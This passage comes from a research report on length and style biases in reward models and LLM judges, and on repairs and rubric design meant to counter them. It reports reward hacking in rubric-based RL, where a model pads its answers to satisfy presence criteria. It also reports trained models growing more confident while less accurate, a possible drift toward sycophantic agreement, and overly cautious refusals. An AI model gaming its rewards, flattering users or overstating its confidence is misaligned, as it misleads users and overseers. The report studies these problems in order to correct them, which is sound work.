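Researchers use the votes to estimate each system's strength together with a weight for how strongly judges favour a style feature, such as answer length. They then rank the systems by strength alone. Suppose system A beats system B 65% of the time, A's answers are always one standard deviation longer, and the weight for length is 0.3. The log-odds of A winning are 0.62. Subtracting 0.3 for length leaves 0.32, so A's adjusted win rate is 58%.

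This adjustment needs no retraining and is still in use. In 2026, for example, Lamparth and colleagues compared reward models by length-controlled win rates. But w comes from past votes. If longer answers won partly because they covered more of what users needed, the adjustment also removes credit that A earned. It also corrects only for the features on its list, so a system that wins votes by flattery keeps that advantage.

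A reward model's scores can be corrected in a similar way. A method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of answers of about the same length:

corrected reward = reward − average reward at that length

Lamparth and colleagues tried this on the five reward models whose biases Fein and colleagues had measured. Across all answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

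This can happen because requests for an essay draw longer answers than requests for a date, and may also draw higher rewards. A correction fitted to all the answers together then penalises length even between two answers to the same prompt, where the reward model may never have rewarded it. Best-of-N selection and RLHF compare only answers to the same prompt, so they are affected by the correlation within each prompt rather than the overall correlation that the correction removed.

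### Retraining on altered pairs

Developers can also change the reward model's training data. They make pairs of responses that differ only in the cue, label the version without the cue as better, and add these pairs to the data.

In the earlier example of 100 training pairs, the longer answer won 60, so a reward model trained only on length learned a bonus of log(60/40), or 0.41. Adding 20 pairs in which a padded version loses to the original changes the bonus to log(60/60), which is zero. Adding 50 instead changes it to log(60/90), or −0.41, which is an equally strong bias toward shorter answers. The right number of pairs depends on how strong the original bias was, which developers have to estimate.

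Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on counterfactual pairs and cut their average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagreed, from 39.4% to 32.5%, a reduction of about a sixth. Even a perfect reward model would not have reached zero, since a majority of three raters is sometimes wrong about what most people prefer. Zhou and colleagues similarly trained LLM judges and reward models on pairs with injected cues.

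Labelling the two versions as a tie is safer than labelling the padded one as worse. Moya and colleagues proposed training on such ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, 100 ties in the example would reduce the bonus to log(110/90), or 0.20. No number of ties could make the bonus negative, but the drawback is that ties never remove it completely.

Another retraining method, RRM, pairs an answer to the prompt with an answer written for a different prompt. The answer that fits the prompt wins regardless of style, so style stops predicting the winner in these pairs. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM with retraining on rewrites that changed one attribute at a time. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer has the richer style, RRM raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 4.2 percentage points, and the rewrites raised it by 2.0.

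### Removing a direction inside the reward model

A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and typically computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Fein and colleagues look for the part of h that carries the cue. For length, they average h over wordy correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p. They then remove whatever part of h lies along it:

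h′ = h − (p · h) p

Suppose h has only two numbers and the first tracks length, so p = (1, 0). The reward weights are 0.5 and 1. A long answer with h = (3, 4) gets a reward of 5.5, and a short one with h = (1, 4) gets 4.5. After the projection, both become (0, 4) and get a reward of 4.

The method needs few examples and no retraining. In the maths test described earlier, it narrowed the gap between long and short correct answers, both for reward models that favoured length and for those that penalised it. It didn't lower accuracy on the short answers, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 didn't fall significantly.

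Before the repair, the reward models penalised hedging ("I'm not entirely sure") almost regardless of whether the answer was right. After it, every model scored the plain version higher when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version higher when it hadn't. The reward models apparently held some information about their own reliability, which a general penalty on hedging had hidden. Sycophancy and sensitivity to particular models' writing styles resisted the repair. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases are too entangled with signs of quality for a single direction to capture.

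Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the projection method, compared it with the score correction. The table shows the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The last two columns show how often answers picked by the repaired model beat those picked by the original, after controlling for length.

| Reward model | Correlation before repair | After score correction | After projection | Win rate, score correction | Win rate, projection |
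|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Projection moved every correlation with length towards zero and improved the chosen answers for four of the five models. For the AllenAI model, the correlation nearly vanished but the chosen answers got worse, so reducing a reward model's reliance on length doesn't necessarily improve it.

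BIASREDUCER changes the reward weights, w, and leaves the activations alone:

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

If C points the same way as p and λ is 1, each answer gets the same reward as it does under the projection. The methods differ in how they find the direction and decide how much to correct for it. Liu and colleagues train a detector for each attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and take C from the way h varies with the detector's output. They choose the λ that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a fixed limit. For a new set of answers, they estimate which attributes influence the scores most and correct for those. They can do this without knowing which answers people preferred.

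Combining several such edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, 18.0 points on a set of Arena votes where style conflicts with the preferred answer, and 6.9 points on a broader test of judging biases. The first two gains need some caution because, when style always favours the wrong answer, a reward model that has learned to penalise good formatting also scores well. The limit on lost accuracy makes a severe bias of this kind unlikely, but results on hard pairs alone can't rule out a mild one.

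### Correlation and cause

All these repairs remove whatever goes along with the cue in some collection of answers. Ideally, one would ask a causal question: what reward would this answer have received if its length had been different and nothing else had changed? In the notation of causal inference, the repaired score would be

reward(answer | do(length = c))

with the same c for every answer. "Do" means setting the length, as an experimenter would, instead of looking up answers that happen to have it.

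Shinoda and colleagues try to reduce bias by intervening on the neurons that carry signals of it while the reward model scores an answer. SteerRM, another 2026 method, also acts during scoring. It uses a second network to split the reward model's activations into more interpretable features, then suppresses those that respond to markdown. Wang and colleagues report that its best result in the main experiments was a gain of 10.3 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, with a loss of 5.5 points on the easy ones.

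Intervening on a neuron shows how it affects the reward, but not whether the information in it is relevant to quality. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this can't be determined from preference data without further experiments or strong assumptions. Length, for instance, may improve quality directly by allowing a fuller answer, but it may also accompany hedging or padding, so removing all of its influence would also remove any useful part.

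### How a repair can overshoot

RM-Bench can reveal overcorrection because it has easy pairs as well as hard ones. In an easy pair, the correct answer has the richer style, so a bias towards style helps. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on easy and hard pairs.

Wang and colleagues took the reward model they had tested on RM-Bench and retrained it with new weights on its roughly 74,500 training pairs. One version based the weights only on length. If z is how much longer the chosen answer was than the rejected one, in standard deviations from the average difference, then a pair's weight was roughly

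0.97 − 2.5 × z

for z between −1 and 1, and 1 for all other pairs. When a weight came out negative, the researchers swapped the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the better one. This happened whenever z was between about 0.4 and 1.

They compared this with a method called patterning, which estimates how each training pair affects the biases. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model. If the copies that fit a particular training pair better also tended to do better on hard pairs, then giving that pair more weight should help with hard pairs. A pair's weight was

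1 + α × (match between the pair's estimated effects and the target)

where α sets the strength of the repair, and the target was to do better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones. The table gives the accuracy of each version in a single run.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Same style | Hard pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |
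| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |

The length-only repair did very well on hard pairs, but it turned a 46-point advantage for the richer style into a 26-point disadvantage and made the model less accurate overall. Patterning left a 20-point advantage and did much less harm elsewhere.

Some loss of accuracy on the easy pairs is inevitable when the model stops rewarding looks, since it originally got many of them right only because the correct answer looked better. Across five runs on chat questions, patterning came close to the ideal, with accuracy falling from 90.5% to 65.5% on easy pairs and rising from 29.9% to 65.9% on hard ones. It had almost no effect on programming questions.

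The comparison is not quite fair to length-only repairs. Wang and colleagues didn't tune the strength of their length-only repair. They set it to match the scale of the patterning weights, and they acknowledge that another strength might work better. They did tune patterning, using RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. Patterning also requires a lot of computing time, about 2,000 hours on high-end processors to estimate the effects of all the pairs. Developers can reuse the weights for other models, though with uneven results. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter model added 13.6 points on hard pairs for a larger model in the same family but only 2.8 for one from another family.

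Even the gentler method greatly reduced accuracy on one type of question. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right answer is to help and the wrong one is to refuse. On the easy pairs of this type, accuracy fell by 44.1 points. The researchers traced much of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. Resetting their weights to 1 cut the loss to 13.3 points, and the gain on hard pairs overall remained. The longer answers in these pairs were better because they answered the question, but the method had treated the preference for them as length bias.

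The damage showed up because RM-Bench happens to contain such questions. Patterning lowered the overall average by just 0.4 points, so developers who checked only that average would have missed the damage.

### Trading one bias for another

A repair can also remove the bias it targets and still leave the trained model with a new one. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It can arise because cues are correlated. For instance, hedges make answers longer, so a penalty on length also penalizes hedging to some extent.

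They define a feature as spurious if, once the prompt and the other features on a list are known, it says nothing more about the true reward, R, that an answer deserves:

E[R | prompt, other features, this feature] = E[R | prompt, other features]

This is close to the report's definition of a non-diagnostic cue, but it replaces "relevant content" with a list of measured features. If the list omits completeness, length may still carry information about quality and so not count as spurious.

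To model a repair, they write the reward model's score on a fixed collection of answers as a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder:

score = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

The repair subtracts the length term, g₁ × length, from the score. On the answers the researchers used to calculate g₁, the new score has no linear reliance on length, and its reliance on the other features is unchanged. Any check on those same answers will therefore show that the repair worked.

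The repaired score matters because developers then train a model with it. Lamparth and colleagues compare that model with the one developers would have got from the original score, and sort the possible outcomes as follows.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
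| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The right-hand column is broader than the name "substitution" suggests, because it covers a change in either direction. For example, it would include a repair for length that also made a model less sycophantic.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success from contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even when every answer's true quality is known. This report adapts the simple example in their proof by reversing one correlation so that confidence rises.

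The original score adds up three features: length, confidence and true quality. The repair removes length, leaving confidence and quality. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, but they are correlated in the answers of the four different starting models that developers then train with the repaired score. Training raises the features that the score rewards, along with any features correlated with them.

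| In the starting model's answers, correlation of length with | | Average after training, original score → repaired score | | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **confidence** | **quality** | **confidence** | **quality** | |
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful bias substitution |
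| 0 | +0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

The averages are in standard deviations above the starting model. In the third row, longer answers tend to be less confident and slightly better. Rewarding length therefore lowered confidence and raised quality, and removing that reward reverses both effects. The test set and the two scores are the same in all four rows, so the benchmark results are also the same. Adding more features or questions to the test set wouldn't help, because the rows differ in the model that developers are about to train.

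The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF formula, which includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rewards and features must be bounded, and each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. The example uses bell-shaped distributions and scores that are simple sums only to make the calculation easy. It can be this specific because one impossible case is enough to show that no test always works.

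The assumption that the test answers don't come from the starting model matters more. If they do come from it, developers who know the strength of the drift penalty can predict the outcome of training by giving more weight to the answers that training would favour. This works badly when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

Fixed benchmarks still have some use despite the theorem. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error and then optimised a model against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the optimised model's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A good benchmark score therefore makes a good outcome more likely, but it doesn't prove that a particular repair succeeded.

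### A length penalty with a side effect

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on open trivia questions, for which each model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

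| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But the models got more open-ended questions wrong while becoming more confident, and their confidence became a less reliable sign of which answers were right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their levels before training, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

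Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that reward models already penalise hedges, as Fein and colleagues found for this one, and that a length penalty further encourages dropping them. The figures only partly fit that explanation. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points with no penalty and by 43 with the strongest penalty. Of those 19 extra points, 15 come from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence, and the higher confidence doesn't obviously explain the lower accuracy.

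The researchers didn't test whether the reward for confidence had caused the change, or whether the penalised models refused more questions. The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the final figure runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one chat model, one reward model and one set of prompts. It shows convincingly that a penalty can shorten answers and do harm that neither length nor multiple-choice scores reveal, but it provides weaker evidence that optimisation moved from length to confidence.

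Other findings suggest that such side effects may be common. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of penalty, the models' win rates still fell late in training, and the researchers noticed overly cautious refusals. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. Disagreeing tactfully takes more words, so a penalty on length could favour agreement.

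### Checking a repair on the model it produces

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough evidence to establish success as they defined it. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those findings come from the reviewers' own tests, and one concerns the projection method, which helped four of the five reward models. Studies of twelve others reported better answers from the resulting model but didn't measure changes in a stated list of other cues. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure true quality in the resulting model. Many of the 30 may well have worked despite the missing evidence. None of the studies checked how confident the resulting model had become, although a change in confidence is the most likely side effect of a length repair.

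They propose testing a repair on the answers it leads to. Developers would run best-of-N selection or a short round of training with the original reward and again with the repaired one, then compare the results. They would measure true quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A second theorem shows that this information is enough to distinguish the outcomes in the table, provided the list of spurious features is right. Since the same repair can succeed with one starting model and fail with another, they recommend testing it on at least two starting models from different families.

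They also recommend reporting the spread of rewards before and after the repair. If a repair halves every difference between rewards, the rankings stay the same, and so does the score on any benchmark based on rankings. But the repair affects training in the same way as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

When quality falls, developers can try weaker versions of the same repair, subtracting only a fraction c of the length term:

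score − c × g₁ × length

If a partial correction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too large. If no partial correction does, length probably carried real information about quality.

The tests of BIASREDUCER come fairly close to this standard. Liu and colleagues used one of their repaired reward models for both best-of-N selection and training, with starting models from two families. Claude Sonnet 5, which played no part in the reward, judged the resulting answers less wordy, less sycophantic and about as good, but it didn't grade their confidence. Even a complete set of such measurements would show only that the listed features hadn't got worse. It would miss any feature that nobody had thought to list, such as goblins before GPT-5.1.

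## How can comparisons and rubrics be built around diagnostic evidence?

Developers can correct a reward model for length or tone without changing the judging task. They can also redesign the task so that judges look for evidence that separates good answers from bad ones before giving a verdict.

### Four rules from the psychology

The experiments on pots, patients and imaginary students suggest four rules for building comparisons and rubrics around diagnostic evidence. The rules are inferences, since nobody in those experiments judged an AI answer.

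Raters should check both answers for the same things before deciding which is better. With two answers about a medicine, a rater would note whether each gives the right dose, then whether each mentions the main drug interaction, and only then choose. Otherwise the rater may credit one answer for its citations and the other for its clear steps, which is like trying to work out which island a pot came from by looking up mouths for Coral Island and handles for Shell Island. Students who worked with Gloms and Fizos could usually recognise an informative pair of figures, but half of them never put a pair together, so the rating form should pair the evidence for raters. The judgements still won't be fully independent, since the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study rated answers as less factual when they were irrelevant.

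The value of a check depends partly on how often a wrong answer would pass it, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that people tend to leave out. McKenzie (1998) listed ways earlier researchers had drawn people's attention to an alternative hypothesis, such as asking for reasons it might be true. Such reminders don't always work. In an experiment by LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues (2004), a suggested diagnosis strongly influenced which features students saw in an electrocardiogram, and making the alternative diagnoses more salient did not weaken its influence. Counting how many wrong answers pass a check is probably safer than asking judges to imagine how many would.

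Judges should get practice on cases with known answers and be shown what they overlooked. Far more students learned to choose diagnostic pairs when Doherty and colleagues showed them the missing figure as well as the right island. A rater who has just approved a confident wrong answer should therefore be shown the mistake, and perhaps an equally confident answer that is right.

Comparisons should hide or equalise features known to be irrelevant. Asking people to take more care is a poor substitute, because students who expected to justify their predictions about Robert were swayed more by an irrelevant detail, that he played tennis, than other students were. Equalising has some direct support, since photographs stopped making trivia claims more believable when every claim had one.

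### Working out what a criterion is worth

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of criteria. Developers can estimate each criterion's diagnostic value from a small set of answers an expert has already checked. In an invented example, a pharmacist sorts 40 AI answers about medicines into 20 correct ones and 20 with a serious error, and a grader then applies three criteria to all of them.

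| Criterion | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right maximum dose | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4.0 | 0.25 | Keep |
| Lists at least three side effects | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1.4 | 0.6 | Reduce its weight |
| Advises the reader to see a doctor | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Drop |

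If each criterion is worth one point, an answer that lists side effects and recommends a doctor but gets the dose wrong scores 2, while one that gives only the right dose scores 1. The likelihood ratios reverse this ranking. If the criteria are independent among correct answers and among wrong ones, the first answer's ratios multiply to 1.4 × 1.0 × 0.25 = 0.35, which gives a 26% probability that it is correct. The second answer's ratios multiply to 4.0 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 2.4, which gives 71%.

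A suitable weight for each criterion is the logarithm of its pass ratio divided by its fail ratio. This gives 2.77 for the dose, 0.85 for the side effects and 0 for the advice, so the dose should count a little over three times as much as the side effects.

Forty answers are enough to identify the best criterion but not to measure the others precisely. The 95% interval for the dose criterion's pass ratio runs from 1.6 to 9.9, so that criterion almost certainly has some diagnostic value. The interval for the side-effects criterion runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes 1, so that criterion may have none. With ten times as many answers and the same proportions, the side-effects interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 1.7.

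The rubric leaves out advice to see a doctor because that advice is not evidence that an answer is correct. Developers who want it for safety reasons can score it separately. To estimate how well a feature distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, developers need wrong answers of the kind their model actually produces. They also need to repeat the estimates after training, because a model rewarded for listing side effects will soon list them in its wrong answers too.

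Several teams already filter criteria in a similar way, but without an answer key. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, drops criteria that all 16 tested systems pass or all fail. It also drops criteria that the two best systems fail and the worst one passes, and those on which the grader's verdict changes when it grades the same answer again. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, started with 14,450 criteria and kept 3,687 that graders applied consistently. It then removed criteria that didn't distinguish between reports, mostly because nearly every report met them, which left 2,600. The gap in pass rate between the best and worst products grew from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points, but the ranking stayed the same.

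*CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exam questions. It models the chance that a system passes a criterion as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a measures how sharply passing depends on ability. If a is 0, strong and weak systems pass equally often and the likelihood ratio is 1. If it is negative, weaker systems pass more often. The method keeps only criteria with a positive a and prefers the most informative of them.

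These filters take little work because nobody has to establish which answers are correct, but that also makes them partly circular. *Prosa* ranks systems by their rubric scores, and item response theory estimates ability from passes and failures on the same criteria being tested. If most of the criteria favour long answers, a long-winded system will rank near the top, and a criterion that rewards length will appear to detect quality. Testing the criteria on answers already known to be correct or incorrect avoids this problem.

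Other teams ask a language model to inspect the criteria. *APTER* (2026) has one decide whether to keep, modify or delete each criterion, based partly on how well it is expected to distinguish between answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells the model that writes the rubric to check, for example, whether the intermediate steps support the conclusion, rather than just list things an answer should mention. This can catch obviously weak criteria, but the model's estimate of how often wrong answers would pass is still a guess.

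### Does a more structured prompt make a better judge?

Soumik tested four changes to a simple judging prompt on the same five LLM judges whose biases he had measured. The first ran each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The second had the judge score both answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The third required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and the fourth combined the other three.

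He used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, labeled with human preferences, and roughly 200 from LLMBar. Each LLMBar pair contains one clearly better answer and one with superficially attractive distractions, so these pairs come closer to testing whether a judge can ignore non-diagnostic cues. Each cell in the table gives the change in agreement with the labels, in percentage points, first for MT-Bench and then for LLMBar.

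| Judge | Swapped order | Criterion scores | Step-by-step analysis | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8, −4.0 | +2.0, 0.0 | +7.3, +13.0 | +11.5, +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7, −1.5 | +2.0, +2.0 | +2.0, +3.0 | +7.5, +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0, −6.5 | +2.2, −8.0 | +1.0, +4.0 | +4.5, −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5, −11.1 | −1.0, −1.5 | +0.4, +3.0 | +0.7, −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7, −7.5 | 0.0, +0.5 | +0.2, 0.0 | −0.5, −7.0 |

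The largest gain on MT-Bench was 11.5 points, for Claude with the combined prompt. That gain and Gemini Flash's 7.5-point gain remained significant after correction for the 20 comparisons, but Claude's gain from step-by-step analysis remained significant in only one of two statistical tests. On MT-Bench, no judge improved significantly with criterion scores alone, and neither GPT-4o nor Gemini Pro improved significantly with any prompt.

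Swapping did well on MT-Bench and badly on LLMBar largely because of how it handles ties. People called about a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but most of the judges originally called only 3% or 4% of them ties, so recording more ties could raise agreement even if the judges got no better at assessing quality. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake. When the two orders produce different verdicts, developers could keep the benefit of swapping by sending the pair to another judge instead of recording a tie, although Soumik didn't test this. Claude's gain on MT-Bench has a different cause, since the combined prompt reduced its ties from 98 to 50.

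Step-by-step analysis was the only change that never lowered agreement on either benchmark. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro. But the combined prompt increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.28 on pairs where the longer version added no facts. Scoring completeness and depth can explain at most part of this increase, because step-by-step analysis alone raised GPT-4o's figure to +0.26.

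The experiment with criterion scores was also a weak test of asking the same question about both answers, because the five criteria were very general and the judge could ignore its own scores when it chose a winner.

### Checking specific facts

General criteria leave the grader to work out what a correct answer would contain. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to spell this out. They had three language models grade a correct answer and a false but plausible one for each of 490 medical questions, using three kinds of rubric. The first was a single general rubric for every question, and the second adapted general criteria to each question. The third contained specific criteria written with access to the medical knowledge behind the correct answer, so it comes close to giving the grader a reference answer.

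With the general rubric, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. The gap between graders narrowed as the criteria became more specific, as one would expect if stating facts in the criteria makes up for knowledge the weaker graders lack.

Farrow and colleagues measured how often the correct answer scored higher than the false one, counting a tie as half. On the hardest false answers, the specific rubrics had a success rate of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. Without the criteria that checked particular facts, the rate fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Fact-checking criteria were twice as likely as the others to separate the correct answer from the false one. Broad criteria in the general rubric, such as relevance and completeness, contributed little because a false answer can be just as relevant and complete.

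Specific criteria help only if the rubric's writer foresees the mistake. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a single error into otherwise unchanged AI answers and graded both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. The most common result was a tie. The success measure was 0.599 on HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors wrote, and close to chance on HealthBench Professional. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

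Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, although the reviewers agreed they mattered. A rubric might check that an answer recommends paracetamol, but its writer would also have to think to check the dose and every other number that could be wrong. A reference answer has the same gap because it shows what a good answer includes, not which false statements another answer might add. It can also be too narrow. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, notes that many derivations can lead to the same correct answer, so a criterion that demands one derivation would fail good answers.

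### Hiding the style

Soumik recommends putting answers into the same format before judging them, but did not test this. Evidence from other studies is encouraging but indirect. Zarei and colleagues' judges favoured the longer summary much less once all the summaries were about the same length. The reward model that Wang and colleagues tested on RM-Bench was also more accurate when both answers had the same style (70.6%) than when the styles differed (65% on average).

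Removing markdown is easy, but it hides layout that helps the reader. Equalising length or tone means rewriting the answer, which can delete a fact or a justified hedge. One solution would be to judge correctness on plain versions and presentation on the originals, and to use presentation only to choose between answers that are about equally correct. This would meet Fein and colleagues' requirement that a wrong answer never rank above a right one because it is wordier.

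A simpler approach is to tell the judge to ignore style. The prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs the judge not to reward length, headings, confident wording or polish in themselves, and to credit additional content only if it is correct, relevant and not repetitive. This standard is sound, but a judge may not follow it. The same system uses software to check requirements where it can, such as exactly three bullet points, so non-diagnostic cues can't influence those checks.

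### How a rubric can bring length back

Developers increasingly use rubrics as rewards for training, where a model has every incentive to find their weaknesses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. A language model checked each criterion, and the reward was

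(weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

The quality of the grader mattered a great deal. The researchers had three stronger models recheck new passes, the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as satisfied by the model in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of new passes at first and 65% later in training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, they unanimously rejected 15% to 21%, with no upward trend. In about a third of all mistaken passes, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them, so splitting such criteria into single checks should help.

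Better grading did not solve the other problem, which was that the rubrics gave little weight to errors. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria by what the grader had to check. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalised errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%.

Training with the better grader on medical questions raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for penalising criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When answers to the same question were compared across stages of training, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.525), but length had no correlation with avoiding faults.

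A longer answer has more chances to mention whatever the rubric lists. Suppose a criterion asks whether the answer names pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis. If each answer names one diagnosis, passing is strong evidence of correctness. If the model learns to list ten possibilities every time, it passes whether or not it can identify the right one, and the likelihood ratio for passing falls towards 1.

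Three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the questions, and they rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower for factual correctness, relevance and especially conciseness.

Several details qualify this result. The judges without rubrics were told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer, so they were bound to be harder on the trained model. On HealthBench, where penalising criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, these judges still preferred the original model, but in only 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Meeting more presence criteria was also associated with more incorrect claims but not a higher rate of them, so the additional errors may come mainly from saying more. The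 researchers trained one model per set-up and describe their evidence about the criteria as correlational.

### Penalising errors

The obvious reply is to give errors more weight. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) shows how a grader can do this by checking for a "pitfall", a mistake or omission that a good answer should avoid, and giving 0 if it finds one and 1 if it doesn't. Some pitfalls must be omissions, because otherwise an answer that said almost nothing would avoid them all. Credit for avoided faults can also inflate scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues rescored HealthBench this way, the untrained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.474 without any change in its answers.

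*Rubricon* addresses a related problem, in which a criterion asks for something the user's document doesn't give, such as a study's sample size. A grader that checks only whether a number is present will reward an invented figure and fail an answer that says the figure is missing. *Rubricon* therefore drops such a criterion or rewords it so that the honest answer also passes, for instance "gives the sample size or says that the document doesn't state it".

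In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalties stop answers from getting longer. They trained the same small model on the same medical questions with different rewards, then had GPT-5.4 compare each trained version's answers with the original model's, without a rubric.

| Reward | Rubric items covered | Sentences that are necessary and correct | Wins against original model | Length relative to original |
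|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Coverage, with heavier weights on faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 |
| Overall preference of an LLM judge | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

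The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Neither these nor heavier penalties helped much. A likely reason is that each criterion gets a single yes or no, so an answer fails the correctness criterion with its first false claim, and further false claims don't lower its score. The heavier penalties also applied only to faults that someone had written down.

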